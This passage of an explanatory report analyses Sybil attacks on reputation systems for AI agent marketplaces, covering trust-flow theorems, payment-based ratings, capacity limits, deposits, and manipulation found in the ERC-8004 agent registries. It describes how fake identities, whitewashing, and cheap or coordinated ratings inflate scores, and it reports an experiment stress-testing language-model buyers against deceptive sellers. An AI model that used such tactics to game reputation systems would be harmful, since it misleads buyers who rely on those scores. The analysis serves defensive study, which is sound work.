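4. D's operator controls A′, so it now has an identity level with an agent that used to outrank it.

These steps work for any symmetric function and any market in which one agent outranks another. If buyers break ties at random, the operator can make nine copies of the market and own nine of the ten agents tied with A. Copying a large market takes many identities, but Loiseau also gives a stronger version of the theorem: no symmetric function is Sybil-proof even if the attacker can add only one identity. Roughly, this is because the operator could build its copy one identity at a time. Everything it owns ranks below A at the start, and one of its identities is level with A by the end, so at some step adding a single identity must have given the operator one that no longer ranks below A.

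The theorem doesn't apply to EigenTrust, which isn't symmetric. EigenTrust returns some trust to A in every round and none to A′, so exchanging the two changes the result. No trust enters the copied half of the graph, so all four copies score 0. The theorem doesn't apply to maximum flow or opinion chains either, because they start from the buyer. An attacker can copy the buyer's links, but the calculation still starts from the real buyer. To gain anything, the attacker needs a link from an agent that the buyer's trust already reaches.

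An agent with such a link can often exploit it, because trust circulates inside a closed cluster. If none of the trust that U passes to honest agents comes back, and the restart weight is 0.15, U could raise its EigenTrust score 3.6-fold by trusting only one false identity that trusts only U.

Maximum flow prevents this, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that many Sybils can each gain some reputation. If the flow from the buyer to U is $7, U's operator can put 100 identities behind U, each with a flow of up to $7. None of them outranks U, but a buyer that trusted every seller with as much money as its flow could lose $707 to U and the 100 identities.

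Stannat and colleagues say that maximum flow also protects rankings, and Loiseau says that it doesn't. A small example supports Loiseau if attackers can withdraw their own links. Suppose the buyer's links to R and U have capacities of 10 and 1, and R's link to U has a capacity of 10. The maximum flow from the buyer is 11 to U and 10 to R, so U ranks first. If R withdraws its link to U, U's flow falls to 1 and R ranks first without having created any false identities.

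Stannat and colleagues suggest a less demanding goal than full Sybil-proofness. For networks in which agents do work for one another, they consider the ratio of the work an attacker can obtain to the work it must contribute. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if it requires no contributed work or if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that even personalised scores can't prevent such attacks. Suppose U has done some work for the buyer, and a stranger then works for U. A reasonable score gives the stranger some credit, and the buyer does work for it in return. U's operator can create a false identity and report that it did the same work for U. The buyer can't tell the false identity from the stranger, so it does work for one that has done nothing. Stannat and colleagues object that U first had to do real work for the buyer. Their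 standard allows an attacker to receive more work than it contributes, but not to receive unlimited work for a limited contribution.

### One seller behind nine names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how well language models cope with Sybil sellers. In its simulated used-car market, 12 sellers and 12 buyers trade for 50 rounds, and a single deceptive party controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes the listings for all of them. The false sellers offer only poor cars, worth $5,000 to a buyer, and advertise them as better ones. Their listings are in different styles, such as formal, casual and technical, so that they don't look alike.

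In each round, a buyer sees its own last ten purchases and up to five random listings, each with the price, the description and the seller's reputation. It can buy at most one car. After a purchase, it learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received, and a new identity starts at 0.8. When a false seller's reputation falls below 0.3, its controller replaces it with a new identity, so the attack combines Sybil identities with whitewashing.

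Three false sellers together received less than 5% of revenue, whichever of three leading models did the buying. Nine received 10–17%, although they made up 75% of the sellers, so the buyers must have avoided most of the bad cars. But bids also fell, from about 10 a round with three false sellers to 6 with nine, as buyers increasingly skipped suspicious listings. Some of that decline may be because only three honest sellers were left to buy from.

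Sellers' reputation scores were informative, but the buyers didn't use them systematically. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, while the false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused sellers with scores below 0.7 would have avoided many of the false ones, but not a new identity with a score of 0.8.

Karten and colleagues then prompted buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality, check the seller's reputation against the description and look for patterns across listings. With six false sellers and Gemini as the buyer, the prompt cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30% without much loss of trade. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Training a small model on the task raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, but it still bought from false sellers 11% of the time.

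The experiment measures what an attacker gains from using new names and from taking up more of the listings. It leaves out fake praise, because only buyers can vote, so the false sellers can't rate one another. It isn't evidence that language models create false identities on their own, since the researchers wrote the fraud into the rules. They ran each setting only three times.

### Making a false rating cost real money

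Buyers in Agent Bazaar had to detect the false sellers. A market could instead let anyone create identities but make it expensive to benefit from them. In November 2026, Ramji and colleagues proposed Anduin, which rates sellers using x402 payments already recorded on public blockchains, without asking for reviews.

The payment graph has buyers on one side and sellers on the other, and each link shows how much the buyer has paid the seller. A wallet that both buys and sells appears once on each side. To rate a seller U, Anduin starts from the sellers the buyer already pays, such as R. It then looks for R's other customers and for payments from those customers to U.

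Suppose the buyer has paid R $4. One of R's other customers has paid $8 to R and $8 to U, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate U:

- **Flow rating:** the maximum flow from the buyer to U. It is 4, because the buyer's own link to R carries only $4.
- **Sum rating:** Anduin computes the flow through each customer separately and adds the results. The first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, so the rating is 5.
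- **Amplified rating:** Anduin multiplies the buyer's link to R by the number of R's customers who have also paid U, which is two here. The link now carries 8, so the rating is 8.

The sum and amplified ratings let the choices of several customers add up, and this separates sellers that would tie under plain flow.

Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays m dollars to honest sellers can't get a rating above m under any of the three. They assume that the sellers the buyer already pays are honest and that no honest customer has paid U.

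1. Every route from the buyer to U passes through a customer that has paid U. By assumption, the attacker controls all such customers.
2. Each of these false customers must also have paid a seller that the buyer knows, such as R. R is honest, so the attacker doesn't get this money back.
3. The links between honest sellers and false customers therefore have a total capacity of at most m. Every route to U crosses one of them, so they form a cut and the flow can't exceed m.
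4. Amplification enlarges only the buyer's own links, which aren't part of this cut. In the sum rating, each false customer contributes at most what it paid to honest sellers, so the total is again at most m.

Splitting the money among 1,000 false customers doesn't raise the limit. The attacker owns U, so their payments to U cost only transaction fees, but those payments can't lift the rating above m.

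To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues computed them from 90 days of payments ending on 21 June 2026 and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. The test could use only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, those who paid a seller for the first time when that seller already had at least two customers. Each of the 813 had a list of about 381 candidate sellers on average. The researchers then added a false seller to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get it to the top of all 813 lists, assuming a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

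| Ranking method | Buyers whose next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount that the known sellers' other customers paid | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of the known sellers' other customers who paid (co-user counting) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
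| Sum rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Co-user counting is cheap to manipulate because a false customer needs only one tiny payment to R and another to U. The amplified rating predicts almost as well as co-user counting, but faking first place costs 23 times as much. Faking a place in the top 25 costs only 11 times as much. Ranking sellers by total payments makes first place very expensive to fake, because an attacker would need about 12.8 million payments to match the most-used seller, but that ranking gives buyers little information.

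### When a false rating is cheaper

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, but individual buyers are much less well protected. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could rank first on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The attacker only has to beat the best honest candidate on the list, however much the buyer spends. Co-user counting would still be worse, because the attack would cost only $1.86.

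Even $291 may overstate the cost. Ramji and colleagues treat money paid to honest sellers as lost, but the attacker receives a service in return. A company that already buys from R for its own use would get the rating as a by-product.

The bound can fail altogether if the attacker owns a seller that the buyer already pays. Suppose the buyer has spent $5 with a currency converter that secretly belongs to U's operator. False customers can pay the converter any amount, and the operator gets it back. The flow rating still limits this route to $5, since that is all the buyer has paid. But the sum rating counts the $5 again for every false customer, and the amplified rating multiplies the link by their number. With 100 false customers, U would get a rating of $500 for about $3.40 in fees. The two more accurate ratings therefore depend much more on the honesty of known sellers. An operator could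 acquire such a seller by first doing a little honest business with the buyer or by buying an established name.

Ramji and colleagues justify the assumption about honest customers by saying that an honest customer's payment would always reflect genuine service. But customers on x402 commonly pay before they see the goods, so a payment may reflect a successful fraud. Suppose the buyer and another customer have each spent $50 with R, and the other customer then pays U $20 for invented lithium prices. Under the sum rating, the rating of U that the buyer sees rises by $20, and U has made $20 instead of spending it. Anduin gives the victim no way to complain.

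The accuracy figures have a related weakness, because they measure how well a rating predicts what buyers buy, not whether they were satisfied. A buyer who comes back is more likely to have been satisfied. Ramji and colleagues found that weighting each link by the number of different days on which a buyer paid a seller raised the amplified rating's success from 22.8% to 25.5%. They give no attack cost for this version, since a forger would also have to spread payments over several days, and that delay has no obvious price in dollars.

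Ling and colleagues traced many x402 payments to linked wallets, so some of the purchases may not be real choices. Ramji and colleagues report removing self-payments but don't describe grouping linked wallets, so a few of the 813 buyers could be sellers' own accounts.

Like other methods that start from the buyer, Anduin can't help a buyer with no history. A new seller also has no rating until a customer of a known seller pays it. Until then, an honest seller's record looks the same as a false seller's.

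The research comes from Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. Circle would benefit if payment records became a standard source of reputation. Anyone can repeat the analysis, though, because the payments are public.

### Limiting the payment instead of the rating

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, reserves capacity for each payment so that many Sybils can't all use the same flow at once. The buyer therefore has at most $7 at risk with U and its 100 identities at any one time, instead of $707.

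The system's founders choose a few trusted agents, which provide the first capacity. After that, each payment that a buyer rates positively adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, with a capacity equal to the payment. A new seller can also pay a non-refundable fee to receive the same amount of capacity from one of the trusted agents, subject to that agent's budget. A $5 fee lets the seller make $5 of sales at a time, and an attacker that divides the $5 among many identities is still limited to $5 in total.

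These rules would block the earlier scheme in which U makes 100 tiny honest sales and then steals $500, because those sales would create only $5 of direct capacity. A more patient seller could still profit by making $500 of honest sales and then stealing about $500, in addition to its honest earnings.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five regions of the graph as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The amount that honest agents could lose stayed equal to the capacity of the links into the region. Under two simpler policies, which raised payment limits in line with positive ratings or sales volume, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold. The test confirms that the method works as designed, but it held the links into each region fixed, so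 it doesn't show how easily an attacker could persuade honest agents to create more links.

The limit also blocks many honest payments when the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 on the Ethereum graph:

| Paths allowed per payment | Maximum links per path | Payments approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 6 | 41% |
| 8 | 10 | 50% |

The network didn't have enough capacity to carry 44% of the payments by any route. On a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the loosest setting approved every payment. AgentValve would therefore work much better in a mature market than in a new one, where buyers have the least other information about sellers.

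Approving a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices, and longer routes cost more. The median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data is one cent, so AgentValve makes little sense for such purchases unless it runs on a much cheaper blockchain.

AgentValve's limit also applies only to losses at one moment, not to losses over time. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral and releases the capacity. A buyer that takes months to discover that U's lithium prices are invented could lose $7 again and again. A later deadline would give the buyer more time to notice, but would also lock up capacity for longer. Malicious buyers could keep honest buyers from using a route by reserving it, staying silent until the deadline and then reserving it again.

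### Deposits, fees and identity checks

Markets can also attach a cost to the identity itself. This protects against false identities before any trust graph exists, but Ramji and colleagues note that both sides must agree to it before they trade.

| Defence | What 100 false identities cost | Cost to honest agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | The cost of tying up 100 deposits, plus any that the operator forfeits | The cost of tying up one deposit | Somebody has to prove misconduct |
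| Non-refundable entry fee | 100 fees | One fee, which weighs most on small sellers | A large enough theft covers the fee |
| Personhood check | The cooperation of 100 people | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of those who can't get a credential | People can lend or sell credentials |

Deposits work better against dishonest sellers than against false raters. Suppose every identity has to deposit $10, and tying up money costs 1% a month. U's operator uses eight false customers to raise U's Beta score from 0.5 to 0.9. It deposits $80, submits the ratings and withdraws the money a month later, which costs 80 cents in total. The operator loses the deposits only if somebody can prove that the ratings were false. Proving that a seller delivered bad data is often easier, because the customer has the file.

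A non-refundable fee of $10 would raise the cost of the eight customers to $80, but a seller that earns 2 cents a sale would need 500 sales to recover its own fee. Making the deposit or fee proportional to an agent's business would reduce the burden on small sellers, but it would no longer discourage false identities, because ten identities that each do a tenth of the business would pay the same total as one.

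A personhood check gives each person a single credential, much like Friedman and Resnick's once-only certificate, so the eight false customers would require eight people. The protection depends on how much people charge to lend their credentials. Older tests of humanity have a similar weakness. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) notes that an attacker can copy a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy only for humans, onto its own website and let visitors solve it. It adds that each participant has to run such a test itself, because Sybils could vouch for each other's results.

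One person can legitimately run many AI agents, so a market would also have to count all ratings from agents that share a credential as one. Otherwise, one verified person could still supply all eight ratings. Even a perfect check would establish only who is behind an agent. Ramji and colleagues point out that such credentials don't measure the quality of the agent's service, so buyers would still need evidence about its work.

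The purchase price determines which defences are affordable. In an example from Ramji and colleagues, a third party charges at least $1 to evaluate a job before the seller gets paid. That is 100 times the price of a typical x402 purchase but only 0.2% of the price of a $500 dataset. For one-cent purchases, a rating computed from existing payments may be the only defence that costs less than the goods.

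## Do ratings in live agent registries carry information?

Scoring methods need ratings or payments to work on, and the blockchain standard ERC-8004 is an attempt to collect ratings of AI agents in public. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later. It defines three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a transferable token that links to a registration file, where the owner lists the agent's services and how to reach them.
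- The **reputation registry** stores ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two free-form labels, called tags, and a flag that shows whether the rater has withdrawn it. The rater can also link to a file of evidence, such as proof of payment.
- The **validation registry** is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who reran the job.

Anyone with a blockchain address can rate an agent, except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. Raters don't have to show that they have dealt with the agent. U's operator can't rate U from the address that owns it, but can open a second wallet, send it a few cents for fees and rate U from there.

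The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the customer's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited scores to 0–100. The deployed contracts include neither rule. According to the later draft, requiring authorisation would not stop Sybil attacks, since an agent could authorise its own false customers. But the requirement would have made it harder for a stranger to lower a rival's score without first getting a task accepted.

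### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings in all.

| Chain | Registered agents | Share with a valid file and a declared service | Rated agents | Ratings | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 1,559 | 3,058 | 618 |
| BSC | 90,145 | 4% | 4,310 | 29,444 | 76 |
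| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 28,592 | 122,798 | 3,073 |

Most of these agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no registration file. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC. Some placeholders have an innocent explanation, because platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 identities on Base to separate addresses.

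Ratings of placeholders are harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (41%) had no registration file when the study ended. The raters may have known these agents from somewhere else, but a buyer who finds one in the registry can't learn from its entry what it does or how to hire it.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry lets callers select ratings by rater and tag and returns their mean, but it has no official score. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that this mean would have to meet before a buyer could rely on it, and conclude that it meets none.

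The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. The standard lets raters record percentages, response times, revenue in dollars or a yes or no, all in the same field. If one rater gives an agent 95 out of 100 for quality and another records a 1 to confirm that it is reachable, the mean is 48. On Base, 764 ratings exceed 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures. Using only ratings with the same tag doesn't reliably fix this. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, so some raters seem to have used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale.

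**A few ratings must not be able to swing the score.** The contract accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to 0. Capping ratings at 100 would rule out such extreme values, but most agents have so few ratings that a few more could still swing their scores. By calculation, the median agent would need one more top rating to reach a mean of 90, and 68–88% of agents, depending on the chain, would need five or fewer.

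**Each rating must reflect a real dealing.** The evidence files list neither a payment nor a task for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BSC. Raters might have paid without reporting it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each rater on Base had ever paid anyone in USDC by the method that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This test counts a payment to any seller, so it can include raters who never paid the agent they rated, but it misses customers who paid by other means or from a different wallet, and those who used a free service.

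**Manipulation must cost more than it earns.** The median fee for filing a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, and one rating is typically enough to lift an agent's score above 90. At those prices, all 155,300 ratings would have cost about $620.

Xiong and colleagues estimated what is at stake by adding up the x402 payments they could attribute to individual agents on Base. The median paid agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This comparison overstates the incentive to manipulate ratings in one respect, because $0.70 is the agent's total earnings, not the extra income from a better score. The study doesn't establish whether anyone has lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

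### Tracing who paid for the raters' wallets

Cheap manipulation is possible, and to estimate how much has happened, Xiong and colleagues traced how raters' wallets were first funded. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it some. They followed each rater's first funding back to its sender, then to that sender's first funder, and so on. They grouped raters whose trails led to the same wallet and flagged them as likely Sybil identities. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded raters on more than one.

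They then removed every rating from a flagged rater.

| Chain | Raters flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings | Median effect of flagged ratings on scores that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | +11.0 points |
| BSC | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | −9.1 points |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | −0.2 points |

On BSC and Base, most rated agents would have no reputation left. The last column shows that flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on BSC, so agents buying praise doesn't fully explain the pattern.

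Some groups clearly look coordinated:

- **Ethereum:** One wallet funded nine raters, who wrote 90 ratings of just three agents. Of those ratings, 89% were exactly 100.
- **BSC:** One wallet funded 20 raters, who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single 24-hour period.
- **Base:** One operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no transactions afterwards.

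### Could the method flag honest raters?

Shared funding is weaker evidence than these examples suggest. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often receive withdrawals from the same few wallets, so two strangers who use one exchange can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Wallets would also share a funder if a platform paid its new users' first fees, or if a monitoring service openly tested thousands of agents from several wallets of its own. Tracing the money back through several senders makes such accidental links more likely.

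The study calls the groups "candidate" campaigns. It reports no error rate and no results from applying the same method to ordinary wallets that have never rated an agent. If 85% of those wallets on Base also shared a funder with another wallet in the sample, the 90.6% figure among raters would mean very little.

Some of the flagged ratings may come from real customers. On Base, only 770 ratings declare a payment, and the method flags 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues infer that a declared payment is no evidence that a rating is genuine, because raters can type anything into that field. But their appendix matches 669 of the declared payments to real transactions, nearly all of them into the escrow account of a marketplace where clients hire agents. So at least about 600 ratings must have both a real payment and a flag. These raters could be operators who hired their own agents to make the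 ratings look genuine, or real customers whose wallets the same platform funded. The study can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't report whether the raters were the ones who paid.

The Ethereum results are just as ambiguous. There, 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had received flagged ratings, and removing those ratings lowered the agents' median score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers concentrate on the agents buyers are most likely to choose. But agents with working services are also the most likely to have satisfied customers, who might have joined through the same platform.

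How much this matters varies by chain. On BSC, the group of 20 raters wrote about 74% of all ratings, so most of the ratings there come from one source even if every other flag is wrong. The 77.9% figure is less certain, because that group rated only 312 of the 4,310 rated agents. On Base, the 80 wallets wrote less than 1% of the ratings, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the other flagged raters. The missing payments and registration files are better grounds for doubt there than the funding trails.

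The method can also miss coordinated raters because it leaves out wallets funded through contracts, as the 80 wallets on Base were. The flagged shares are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on manipulation.

### Do the ratings agree with anything else?

Ratings can also be tested without identifying the raters, by comparing the same agents' scores on different chains. If ratings measure how good an agent is, agents that score well on one chain should tend to score well on another. Xiong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

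This is the most direct evidence that the scores carry little information about quality, but it has limits. Almost all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to correlate. Raters on the two chains also use different tags, so they may have been measuring different things. Owners themselves claim that the identities on the two chains belong to the same agent, and nobody has verified those claims.

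Most agents have too few ratings to compare. OB-David analysed the Ethereum registries up to 9 June 2026 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch. About 95% of agents had no raters, and only 179 of some 34,000 had more than one. Agents with more blockchain activity tended to have better reputations, but OB-David cautions that busier agents may simply have more chances to receive feedback.

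The analysis also found that agents rarely rate each other. Most ratings came from wallets that don't belong to a registered agent. That is a problem for methods such as EigenTrust, because the chain of trust stops after one step if the raters have no ratings.

One forum user questioned whether the missing links show a lack of trust or only a lack of records, since agents may deal with and judge each other without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David accepted that this could be a serious limitation on Ethereum, where fees are high, and pointed to much more activity on chains such as Base. Under the draft specification, agents should rate from the wallet they list in the identity registry, but an agent that uses another wallet looks like an outsider, so some apparent outsiders may be agents.

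### A record of feedback, not a score

The standard's designers never promised a reliable score. In the first draft, they expected scoring and aggregation to happen mostly outside the blockchain. In the later draft, they warn that a summary of ratings from unselected raters is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and say the standard's contribution is to make the signals public in one format. They expected other people to build services that judge the raters, so that buyers could count only ratings from raters they trust.

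Xiong and colleagues answer that these services don't yet exist in the form the specification describes. Existing services would have to start from the same ratings. One of them, Helixa, computes its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's mean, but this protects only buyers who use Helixa.

A public record lets anyone trace who funded a rater, which outsiders usually can't do on a private shopping site, and the study depended on that openness. But a better formula can't recover information that nobody recorded. A buyer that counts only raters it trusts will usually find that none of them has rated the agent it is considering.

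Some developers have taken the designers' position further. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the builder of the CardZero payment wallet describes a parallel registry on Base that computes no overall score. Each rating instead includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the published rules the rater claims to have followed. Buyers can then compare ratings made under the same rules. This solves the problem of mixed scales but doesn't show that a rater followed the rules honestly.

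### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard. They have not built or tested them.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | Placeholders in search results | A live agent can still do bad work |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and define one tag for an overall rating | Mixed scales | Raters can lie within the range |
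| Use a median or trimmed mean, and cap each value and each rater's influence | Single ratings or raters that dominate a score | One operator can use many wallets |
| Require a link to a payment or task, or at least count ratings with and without one separately | Ratings with no dealing behind them | Operators can pay themselves |
| Make influence costly, through a deposit or a weight based on payments | Cheap manipulation | Honest raters bear the cost too |
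| Cap influence per funder or verified identity, and apply the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's funding group | Sybil identities | Honest raters who share a funder lose influence |

The first three would be worth adopting even if the others prove impractical, because they correct errors that arise without dishonesty. For instance, capping each rater's influence would deal with the rater on Base who rated a single agent 1,181 times.

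The other three are meant to establish whether a rating is true, and they are harder to get right. A payment requirement would at least create a financial trail for false ratings, but linked wallets already account for most x402 payments, so a payment alone is weak evidence that a rating is true. Charging raters could also drive away honest ones, who gain nothing from rating. On Base, the fee for a rating is already about a quarter of the price of a typical one-cent purchase. The cap per funder depends on the same tracing that may have flagged honest customers. It would be safer to give less weight to ratings from a group that shares funding, and to discard them only if the group's behaviour also looks coordinated.

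### What has changed since May

The registries have kept growing, although sources disagree on how fast. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 chains on 3 August. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agents above 550,000 by October. In early December, *Where anyone was rated*, a live page from ASPERN, which sells background checks on agents, showed 2.36 million registrations and 912,753 ratings.

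These sources don't all count the same things. Jin and colleagues found 11,705 ratings on BSC in August, less than half the number Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. Raters can't delete ratings, only mark them as withdrawn. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a registry's public data service, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain records directly.

The number of ratings has grown, but ASPERN reports that 92% of rated agents have exactly one rater and that ten addresses wrote 34% of all ratings. Some of those ten may be monitoring services, whose ratings could help a buyer judge whether U is online but not whether its lithium prices are correct.

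The validation registry could supply that kind of evidence, but it is barely in use so far. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the main networks as of May. In July, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) described its own ERC-8004 deployment and listed only the identity and reputation registries. A developer in the designers' forum thread presents a validation service in which anyone can challenge a result and the loser of the dispute forfeits a deposit. However, its contract for connecting to ERC-8004 runs on a test network.

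*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a companion proposal, describes a job contract in which the customer locks up the payment, the agent submits its work and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. That decision could then feed into the agent's reputation as a rating tied to a particular job and a real payment. The rating would still be only as reliable as the evaluator, and an operator who controlled all three parties could approve its own work for little more than the transaction fees.

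## How can an endorsement pass trust to an agent that has not earned it?

A score that counts only trusted raters gives no weight to praise from new accounts, so U's operator needs just one rater that buyers trust. R, with its 190 good reports, might vouch for U for a fee, or because R's operator secretly owns U. In either case, R's own record would be genuine, earned by doing good work.

### What a bad endorsement costs the endorser

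In the four-agent EigenTrust example, the pre-trusted agent A trusts B and C equally, the other three trust only A, and nobody trusts D. Suppose C now splits its trust equally between A and D. With a restart weight of 0.15, the final scores satisfy

- A = 0.85 × (B + 0.5 × C + D) + 0.15
- B = C = 0.425 × A
- D = 0.425 × C = 0.181 × A

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives A = 0.695 × A + 0.15, so A = 0.492. The table also shows two more extreme cases.

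| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trusts D | 0.541 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0 |
| C gives D half its trust | 0.492 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.089 |
| C gives D all its trust | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.163 |
| C gives D half its trust, and D and an accomplice trust only each other | 0.327 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.213 |

C's score falls because less trust returns to A, C's only source of trust. But B's score falls by the same amount, although B has endorsed only A. C therefore loses nothing relative to B, its honest competitor, even in the last case, where D overtakes them both.

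D could cheat every customer except C and keep its score. Suppose A hires D and gets a useless result. EigenTrust treats a bad supplier like an unknown one, so A's share for D stays at 0 and no agent's final score changes. A's trust in C also stays the same, because it depends only on the work C has done for A.

Methods that only pass trust forward generally do not hold an endorser accountable for the agents it endorsed. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) compares five of them, including PageRank and EigenTrust, and finds that none does.

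### Malicious spies

Kamvar and colleagues tested this attack in their original EigenTrust paper. They simulated a file-sharing network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and 40 malicious ones. Some malicious peers were "spies", which uploaded only genuine files and divided their trust equally among their partners. The partners uploaded only fake files and trusted one another. The researchers tried ten ways of dividing the 40 peers between the two roles, with the number of spies ranging from 0 to 35.

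With 500 genuine uploads, the group using spies got other peers to download about 5,000 fakes. When every malicious peer instead mixed genuine files with fakes, 500 genuine uploads led to only about 2,500 fake downloads. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of using spies, because the second test had 20 malicious peers and the first had 40.

The more important difference is that spies can continue indefinitely. A peer that uploads more fakes than genuine files eventually loses the trust of the peers it deals with, but a spy never uploads a fake, so its score doesn't reveal what it is doing.

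A group may need only a few spies. Kamvar and colleagues report that one way of dividing the group between spies and partners did nearly as much damage as the others with only about 100 genuine uploads. They identify it as the division with no spies, but a group without spies would upload no genuine files, so they may have meant the one with a single spy and 39 partners.

In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), Donato, Paniccia and colleagues ran the attack on a network with 105 honest peers. Under EigenTrust, the share of downloads that were fake was 10% when spies and their partners made up 5% of peers, and 56% when they made up half.

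### Letting only relevant trust pass

One way to limit the effect of such endorsements is to count them only on subjects the endorser knows. TrustFlow, which Seliuchenko published in March 2026, represents each agent's reputation as a vector, a list of 384 numbers. A language model produces similar vectors for texts on similar subjects, so the direction of an agent's vector indicates what the agent is known for. The vector's length indicates how much trust the agent has gained. TrustFlow also turns a buyer's query into a vector, and favours agents whose reputation vectors are long and point in the same direction as the query's.

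TrustFlow treats a call from agent i to agent j as an endorsement of j. In slightly simplified notation, each round of the calculation gives j the reputation

r_new(j) = α × Σ w(i,j) × f(r(i), e(i,j)) + (1 − α) × t(j) + x(j)

The sum runs over every agent i that has called j.

- r(i) is the caller's current reputation.
- w(i,j) is j's share of the caller's outgoing links. Each caller's shares add up to 1.
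- e(i,j) is a vector of length 1 for the subject of the call.
- f is a filter that lets through the part of r(i) that is relevant to that subject.
- t(j) is a starting profile based on j's public content, and x(j) is outside evidence, such as j's standing on the web.
- α is usually 0.85.

One such filter is projection, f(r, e) = max(0, r · e) × e. Suppose R has a reputation of length 1 for lithium prices and gives U half of its outgoing weight. If R calls U about translation, and the vectors for the two subjects are at right angles, no reputation passes. If the call is about lithium prices, all of R's reputation passes the filter, and U gains 0.85 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.425. D gained the same fraction of C's score under EigenTrust. The filter therefore does not weaken endorsements within R's field.

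The calculation always settles on a single answer. To see why, start it from two different sets of reputations and update both once:

1. The terms t(j) and x(j) are the same in both versions, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other.
2. The filter never increases the distance between two vectors. If the two versions of r(i) differ by a distance g, this adds at most α × w(i,j) × g to the difference at j.
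3. Agent i's shares add up to 1, so its difference contributes at most α × g to all agents together.
4. The total difference therefore shrinks to at most 85% of its previous size in each round, and to below 1% of the original after 29 rounds.

In the proof sketch, Seliuchenko instead assumes that the weights of an agent's incoming links add up to at most 1. The sum can exceed 1 for a popular agent, but adding up the differences over all agents avoids the problem.

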